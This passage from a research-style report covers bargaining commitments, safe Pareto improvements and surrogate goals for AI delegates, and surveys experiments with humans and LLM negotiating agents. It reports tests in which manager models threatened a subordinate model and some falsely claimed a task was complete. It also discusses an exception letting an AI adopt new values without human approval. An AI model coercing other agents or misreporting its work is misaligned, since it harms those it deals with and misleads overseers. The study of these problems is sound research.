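Surrogate goals have the same difficulty. Once a refusal no longer hurts the target, he would like his delegate to refuse every threat to burn money. But the threatener would then lose 0.9 by making such a threat, so she would go back to making real threats if the delegate still gave in to 30 per cent of them. The surrogate goal protects the target only as long as his delegate keeps giving in to threats to burn money as if a refusal could hurt him.

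Delegates can become more insistent without anyone intending it. If clashes now do little harm, principals who copy the delegates that earned the most will tend to copy the ones that insist on their preferred outcome.

### Keeping demands where they were

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda proposes two conditions that a player's demands could meet to give others a reason to join her in an SPI.

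Participation independence means that her demands are the same as they would have been if the other player had not taken part in the SPI. In the two-plan game, player 1 could enforce this by offering the fallback only if player 2's contract insists no more often against her than against somebody without a fallback. Suppose both would otherwise insist half the time. The table shows what player 2 can then expect:

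| | Player 2 insists half the time | Player 2 always insists |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback for everyone | 3 | 3.5 |
| Fallback only if she doesn't raise her demands | 3 | 2.5 |

The condition removes player 2's reason to be more aggressive towards people who offer a fallback. It also seems to fix a problem with the algorithm that DiGiovanni and colleagues published. According to the agenda, this algorithm needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The Center still has to confirm formally that making the offer conditional solves the problem.

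A player can get around participation independence by demanding more from everyone. Suppose player 1 expects almost everyone to accept the fallback, so she insists nine times out of ten whether they accept it or not. If player 2 still insists half the time, player 2 gets 2.2 by accepting the fallback and 1.3 by refusing it. She should accept, but she would have got 2.5 if nobody had heard of the fallback. Even if she always insisted, she would get only 2.3.

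Foreknowledge independence is meant to prevent this by requiring player 1 to make the same demands she would have made if she had known beforehand that player 2 would not take part. In the example, she would then have insisted only half the time. The agenda links this condition to an objection by the researcher Vojtěch Kovařík, who argues that the usual account of SPIs is unrealistic because it treats players as if they chose their strategies without knowing that SPIs exist.

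Both conditions are still working definitions. The agenda gives a simple argument for participation independence: a player who takes part is in no worse a bargaining position than one who refuses. Its argument for foreknowledge independence is more tentative, although some SPI researchers consider that condition important. The two-plan game supports their view, because participation independence alone doesn't stop both players from ending up with (2, 2).

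Foreknowledge independence is also harder to achieve. Sealing both players' demands before anyone mentions a fallback would work once, but players who have seen this done will expect it next time. Oesterheld gives the example of somebody who plans to have an AI manage his resources in 20 years. If he trains his AI systems differently in the meantime because he knows he will use surrogate goals, his eventual demands will already reflect that knowledge.

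The agenda suggests that it may help for a delegate to adopt a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand or concede, because the delegate then still has something to lose from a threat. If it instead sets its demands on behalf of a principal who knows that threats are now harmless, nobody has a reason for restraint. The principal would therefore have to hand over the bargaining decisions as well as the goal, and avoid choosing the delegate for its toughness.

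### Proof, timing and signalling

Both conditions concern what a player would have done in a different situation, which is difficult to prove. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's programs exactly, so player 1 can check how player 2's program would have responded to a contract without a fallback. An open question in the agenda is whether a surrogate goal could make the proof easier. If a principal leaves all bargaining to a delegate, the other side might only have to verify that the delegate has the new goal.

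Players may also choose not to look at every detail, because an agent that responds to everything it reads is easier to exploit. The agenda raises the concern that such a player might rely on a crude signal, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. Suppose player 2 refuses to take part and always insists against anyone who offers a fallback. If player 1 still insists half the time, her expected payoff falls from 4 to 1. The belief that nobody punishes renegotiation would then be false, and player 1 would regret having advertised her willingness to renegotiate.

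The theorem also assumes that the players commit independently. Suppose instead that player 1 can visibly commit to X first. Without a fallback, player 2 gives way and player 1 gets 8. With a fallback of (2, 2), player 2 gets 2 whether or not player 2 gives way, so player 1 might get only 2 and has a reason to refuse the fallback. The players could fix this by lowering the fallback to (2, 1.9), so that player 2 does slightly better by giving way. The agenda mentions unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds when one player moves first, but says this needs more careful checking.

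Refusing an SPI can also signal aggressiveness, which the Center's research page lists as one of three obstacles to agents choosing SPIs, alongside higher demands and the selection problem. In the two-plan game, a player who turns down a harmless fallback may look more determined to get her own plan. If that makes the other player more likely to compromise, refusing could be worth more to her than the fallback's protection. Refusing is most tempting when players meet repeatedly or don't know each other's payoffs. The theorem doesn't cover the second case, because it assumes that everyone knows the payoffs.

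Even a fallback without any of these problems may not be the best available contract. Oesterheld has pointed out that even if an SPI is better than the players' default, it doesn't follow that they should prefer it to all their other options. In the two-plan game, two contracts with the neutral clause described earlier would turn a clash into (6, 3). Both players might then insist all the time, but their insisting would do no harm because the result is efficient. The advantage of the (2, 2) fallback is that players can accept it even if they disagree about the Nash lottery. A contract could include both, using the lottery if the two sides name the same rule and (2, 2) if they don't.

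The agenda also warns that people or AI systems might rule out SPIs by accident, for instance by making crude commitments before considering the alternatives. It gives the example of developers who prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend crude commitments.

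The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and says this would probably add very little risk of misalignment. The actual risk depends on how well the developers can define the exception in advance, since no human would check whether the new goal was harmless.

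## Testing commitments on people and on AI agents

Most of the results so far depend on how players respond to each other's commitments. A tough contract helps the player who commits to it only if the other side gives way, and a policy of refusing threats deters only players who expect the refusal. Experiments can show whether people and AI agents respond as the theory assumes.

### What to measure

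A test should record how players split the gains and how much they lose through delay, as well as how often they agree. The rate of agreement is the easiest thing to measure, but it can be high even when the result is bad. If two delegates in the two-plan game always agree on X, they waste nothing, but player 2 gets 2 every time instead of the 3.5 she could expect from a coin toss.

Threats are harder to measure, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Suppose the threatener in the running example, who demands 3 units, meets 100 targets and harms none of them. She may have made no threats, or threatened all 100 and collected 300 units. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to count the threats made, the targets who give in, and the threats carried out after a refusal.

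The test also needs enough trials. This threat is profitable if a delegate gives in more than 25 per cent of the time. A delegate that gives in 30 per cent of the time has about a 24 per cent chance of giving in fewer than five times in 20 trials, and its principal would then wrongly think the delegate was safe.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating AI agents, counts a message as threatening only if it implies bad consequences for not complying, puts coercive pressure on the partner, and aims to change what the partner does. By this rule, an agent makes a threat if it says it will take everything and void the round for both unless its partner leaves it a certain item, but not if it neutrally explains that taking too much will void the round. The rule covers only what an agent writes, which the agent may not mean, so a test should also check what the agent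 does after a refusal.

A surrogate goal, or another change that helps a delegate handle threats, may also affect the rest of its behaviour, so the test should include situations without threats.

### Delegates and stubborn bargainers

In theory, hiring a delegate helps because the principal can bind him. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested delegation in an ultimatum game, where a proposer has no need to bind herself because her offer is already final. Proposers still got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was mandatory or optional, so commitment can't be the whole explanation for why people delegate.

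Responders did worse when they used a delegate whose contract the proposer could not see. Proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept tough offers. According to Katz's result, a contract that outsiders cannot see should make no difference, but here it hurt the responders who used one.

People also lie about delegating. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), the proposer could claim that a third party had chosen the division, and the responder had no way to check. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and blamed the third party. A principal who relies on having a delegate should therefore be able to prove that it has delegated the decision.

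*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) tested the theory that firms' owners will give their managers aggressive contracts, which reward sales as well as profit. Owners in a two-firm market could offer this sales bonus or pay their managers for profit alone, and they rarely offered the bonus. This was a sensible choice, because when only one manager had the bonus, the managers did not set output as the theory predicts.

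The evidence on stubborn bargainers is more favourable to the theory. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran experiments based on Abreu and Gul's earlier model of stubborn players. Some participants imitated the stubborn types that the experimenters had introduced, while some others seemed ready to give in from their opening demand. The results matched the theory qualitatively, which supports the claim that people imitate stubbornness but gives weaker support to predictions as precise as the concession rates in the two-plan game.

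### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player can also pressure another without announcing a commitment. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how to do this in a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat many times.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the divorce example, a player who cooperates always gives up 1 unit, and the other player gains 3. Suppose player 1 is aggressive if player 2 was aggressive in the last round, and cooperates with a probability of 60 per cent if player 2 cooperated. Each time player 2 cooperates, they give up 1 unit and can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 units in return, for a net gain of 0.8. Player 1 receives 3 units and gives up 0.6 on average, for a net gain of 2.4.

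Player 2 therefore does best by always cooperating, but no matter how player 2 plays, player 1's long-run gain over constant aggression is three times player 2's. Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies all enforce a fixed ratio of this kind, and no opponent can earn more than the player who uses one.

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) compares extortionate strategies with generous ones. A generous strategy gives the other player a similar incentive to cooperate but never earns more than she does. The table shows one strategy of each kind for the divorce example, with the strategy's own payoff first.

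| | Extortionate | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 60% | 100% |
| Cooperates after the other was aggressive | 0% | 40% |
| Payoffs if the other always cooperates | (3.4, 1.8) | (3, 3) |
| Payoffs if the other never cooperates | (1, 1) | (0.6, 2.2) |

Whether the first strategy is extortion in the sense used for threats depends on the default. If the players would otherwise both be aggressive, player 1 is offering to raise player 2's payoff from 1 to 1.8. If they could have expected mutual cooperation, player 1 is using aggression to take 1.2 units from player 2.

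Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The program used a strongly or mildly extortionate strategy, or a strongly or mildly generous one. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing against a program. Whichever strategy they faced, they would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

The students cooperated 67.7 per cent of the time with the generous programs but only 34.2 per cent of the time with the extortionate ones. The strongly extortionate program earned 19.2 cents per round, while its opponents earned about 13. The strongly generous program earned 23.7 cents, while its opponents earned about 28. The extortionate programs outearned every student they played but earned less overall than the generous programs.

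In the divorce example, if player 2 cooperated at the rates seen in the experiment, the extortionate strategy in the table would earn 1.8 per round and the generous one 2.2. The generous strategy is the better choice if it raises player 2's cooperation rate by more than about 17 percentage points.

Refusing to cooperate cost the students money. When somebody facing the strongly extortionate program cooperated 10 per cent less, she lost 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9. During the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs. More than half of all participants later said they cared about equality. These results suggest that someone who makes a threat should expect some people to refuse, even if those people have not committed to refusing.

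However, the stakes were small, and the students may not have had time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. The generous programs also opened by cooperating, while the extortionate ones opened with aggression, so a bad first impression may explain some of the difference.

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that participants tried to get more than their opponents, but succeeded only in games where extortionate strategies were part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

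Unequal power also helps the extorter. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 more powerful players behaved extortionately. They earned an average of 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other powerful players. The extorters' weaker partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. But the players chose whether to extort, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

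Refusal may not change an extorter's behaviour if she has another source of reward. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous ones did. Their partners often punished them by refusing to cooperate, but the extorters did not become more cooperative in the last 19 of the 49 rounds. A €10 bonus still made extortion profitable for them. Predicting whether refusals will deter a delegate therefore requires looking at everything its principal rewards it for, including any bonus for beating the other side.

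### Choosing selfish representatives

Principals may prefer delegates who are tough on others. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studied this in a game modelled on climate negotiations. Each player starts with €40 and can contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the group reaches its target of half its total starting money, all players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose what they have left.

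The researchers ran three treatments with 15 groups each. Each group had six people playing for themselves in the first treatment and 18 in the second. In the third, each group's 18 people formed six "countries" of three, and one representative decided for each country. Every group played three games, and the countries could replace their representatives after the first two.

Milinski and colleagues classed players as selfish if they contributed less than €20, the average per person needed to reach the target. The treatment with representatives had the largest share of selfish players. The representatives whom voters re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those whom voters replaced. In the election before the third game, candidates who made selfish pledges were also overrepresented among the winners. But voters mostly chose people like themselves. Those who made selfish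 pledges gave 71 per cent of their votes to other selfish candidates, and those who made fair pledges gave 79 per cent to fair candidates.

The selfish players earned more than the fair ones because the fair players often made up for the missing contributions, covering the whole shortfall in 73 of the 135 games. Over the three games, the share of groups that reached the target rose from 40 to 67 per cent, and only the fair players increased their contributions.

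This result differs from the prisoner's dilemma experiment, where people resisted extortion. Milinski and colleagues suspect that the higher stakes explain the difference, and the payoffs support this. A fair player who has paid €20 has €20 left, but would keep only €2 of it on average if the group missed the target. If her contribution would decide whether the group reaches the target, she gains by paying up to €18 more.

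Sending selfish representatives was still risky. Groups with representatives contributed less towards their targets than groups of six individuals and earned less on average. In the first game, before anybody had voted, only a third of the groups with representatives reached the target, compared with 60 per cent of the groups of six individuals. Acting for others in front of an audience may therefore make people more competitive, even if nobody chose them for their toughness.

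### Individual and common commitments

The form of a commitment can matter as much as who makes it. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, had groups of four negotiate contributions to a project that would benefit them all. The players had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the project. There were 500 participants in total, and the researchers compared three kinds of negotiation:

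- In the individual version, each player commits only herself.
- In the complex common version, the players negotiate a list with a separate contribution for each of them. It binds them only if everyone in the talks accepts the same list.
- In the uniform common version, each player proposes one minimum contribution for everybody, and the lowest proposal binds them all.

The uniform version changes the players' incentives. One player gets back only 0.4 units for each unit that anyone contributes, so if she contributes 1 unit alone, she loses 0.6. But if all four players are in the talks and hers is the lowest proposal, raising it by 1 makes everybody contribute another unit, so she contributes 1 more and gets back 1.6. She can't end up committed to more than she proposed, so she can safely propose what she really wants.

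The table shows how much players contributed, as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

| Type of commitment | Players who joined the talks, if agreements were binding | Contributions if agreements were binding | Contributions if they weren't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| Complex common | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform common | 82% | 83% | 52% |

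When players reached complex agreements, their commitments averaged 87 per cent of the best amount. But only 43 per cent of these negotiations ended in agreement. The players had many possible lists to choose from, and each wanted the others to pay more.

When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all the players the same money and benefits, the difference between the two common versions disappeared. Players contributed 58 per cent under the complex version and 57 per cent under the uniform one. An equal contribution was then an obvious choice, so the players could agree on it without a special rule. This fits the experiments in which focal points worked best when payoffs were equal.

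The experimenters decided which kind of commitment each group would negotiate, so the results don't show that players would choose the uniform version themselves. The uniform version also suits problems in which everyone can contribute in the same unit. In the two-plan game, the players have no comparable contributions to match, and they would still have to agree on a lottery. With many parties, the least willing one could hold everyone to a very low minimum. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest that a smaller group of countries could begin with a common carbon price and bring in others later.

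Another climate experiment, *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, let some players make agreements among themselves before the main talks. These early commitments did not necessarily make the group more cooperative, and they widened the gap between the demands of high and low emitters.

### AI agents that bargain

Language models can now play both sides of a negotiation, which makes large tests cheap. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, and the buyer knew more about likely demand. The models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time, but took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. This delay wasted between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains,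 depending on the penalty for delay.

How the two sides split the gains depended on which company made the model. When both sides used a model from the same company, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 with Google's and 70 with Alibaba's. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the most capable ones never did. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check on profits for the weaker models. A principal could write the same check into a delegate's contract as a floor on profits.

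The split depended most on how patient the agents were prompted to be. These instructions, which both sides knew, explained 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design produced. In alternating-offers bargaining, a more patient player gets more, and here a principal could make her agent more patient than she was, just as she might hire a tough delegate. The best level of patience varied by model and role, so she would still need to test it.

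Rules for making offers can help agents reach agreement, but they do not guarantee honesty. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models, with 30 trials per condition. Structured protocols raised the models' agreement rates from about 97 and 93 per cent to 100 per cent for both. In a separate auction where bidding truthfully was the best strategy, one model bid its exact value every time and the other did so only once. A contract that relies on honest reports may therefore work with one delegate and fail with another.

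### AI agents that commit and threaten

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, let agents learn through trial and error when to commit. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Each agent announces the action it proposes to take.
2. All agents see the proposals and decide whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If everyone commits, they have to carry out the plan. Otherwise, each chooses freely.

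Zhu and colleagues prove that this procedure makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and that this equilibrium is better for both players than the alternatives. In more complicated games, their agents also learned faster and earned more than agents trained with other methods. Unlike many other conditional commitments, the procedure doesn't require anyone to reveal a strategy or program code. It also doesn't let an agent commit to harming another agent that refuses, since no agent can bind itself without everyone's consent.

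But the procedure doesn't settle which efficient outcome to choose. If player 1 proposes X in the two-plan game and player 2 proposes Y, the joint plan is mismatched and both have reason to reject it. Rejecting it returns them to the original game.

Even nonbinding promises can reduce conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), language models repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. The payoffs were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, and a single attack ended the game. Each of four models played 20 games in each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games.

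| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three agents instead of two | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know the game lasts ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% |

The messages helped even though an agent could promise peace and then attack. Theory predicts the result for games of a known length. Agents have no reason to hold back in the last period, so they have none in the period before it either, and so on back to the start. Anyone who tests delegates should therefore decide whether to tell them when the interaction will end. This game was especially harsh because an attack ended it, leaving no chance to retaliate.

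Models may also threaten other AI systems without being told to. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes tests in which one model managed another that refused a task. Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor lied about the result. The models from all other developers made threats, and Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that the task was complete. Describing the two models as manager and subordinate instead of peers led to high levels of coercion among these other models. It also made models more likely to notice that they were in a test, so their behaviour in real use could differ.

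### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can respond to harmless substitute threats as they would to real ones. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with several versions of a threat. In one, a company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost it. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

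The model could only give in or refuse, and the researchers collected 20 answers for each scenario. They compared four methods:

1. A prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, teaches the model to answer threats to burn money as it would have answered the real ones.
3. A three-step program asks the model whether it faces a threat to burn money, has it rewrite any such threat as the real one, and then asks it to respond to the rewritten text.
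4. The same three-step program uses a model with extra training in the rewriting step.

The three-step method is meant to keep the delegate from refusing more often just because a refusal is now harmless. The model that makes the decision receives only the rewritten threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, it will respond as it would to a real threat.

Fine-tuning matched the model's ordinary responses to threats most closely, and the three-step method was a close second, with or without the extra training. The prompt did much worse. It also changed how the models responded to real threats, while the other methods barely affected those responses.

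The researchers tested for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points when the models could reason before answering, and by more than 10 when they couldn't. The prompt also sharply lowered the test scores of one model, Claude 3 Opus, mainly because the model more often refused to answer.

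In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote instructions that made the responses more varied and told the models to ignore pointless threats. The experiment shows how well each method can reproduce a given pattern of responses, but not that the pattern was good. Before adding a surrogate goal, a principal should check whether the delegate gives in to pointless threats, because such a delegate will pay people who have no power to harm anyone.

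The match also has to be very close. Suppose the delegate in the running example gives in to the real threat 30 per cent of the time and to the threat to burn money 27 per cent of the time. If both acts would cost the threatener 1 unit, she will prefer the real threat. She would switch to burning money only if it cost her less than about 0.84. An error of 3 percentage points, which may look small in a test, can therefore be enough to remove the protection.

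The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model refused to do the rewriting so often that the three-step method produced valid answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the much more capable models now available. Those models may be better at following a simple prompt, but also at noticing that a threat is harmless.

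The experiment also didn't include a threatener who could choose which threat to make. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract from a delegate with each kind of threat. Such tests could also let the delegate do more than give in or refuse. For example, a restaurant owner might answer damaging rumours with an advertising campaign, but it is unclear what his delegate should do in place of that campaign when the company only threatens to burn its own money.
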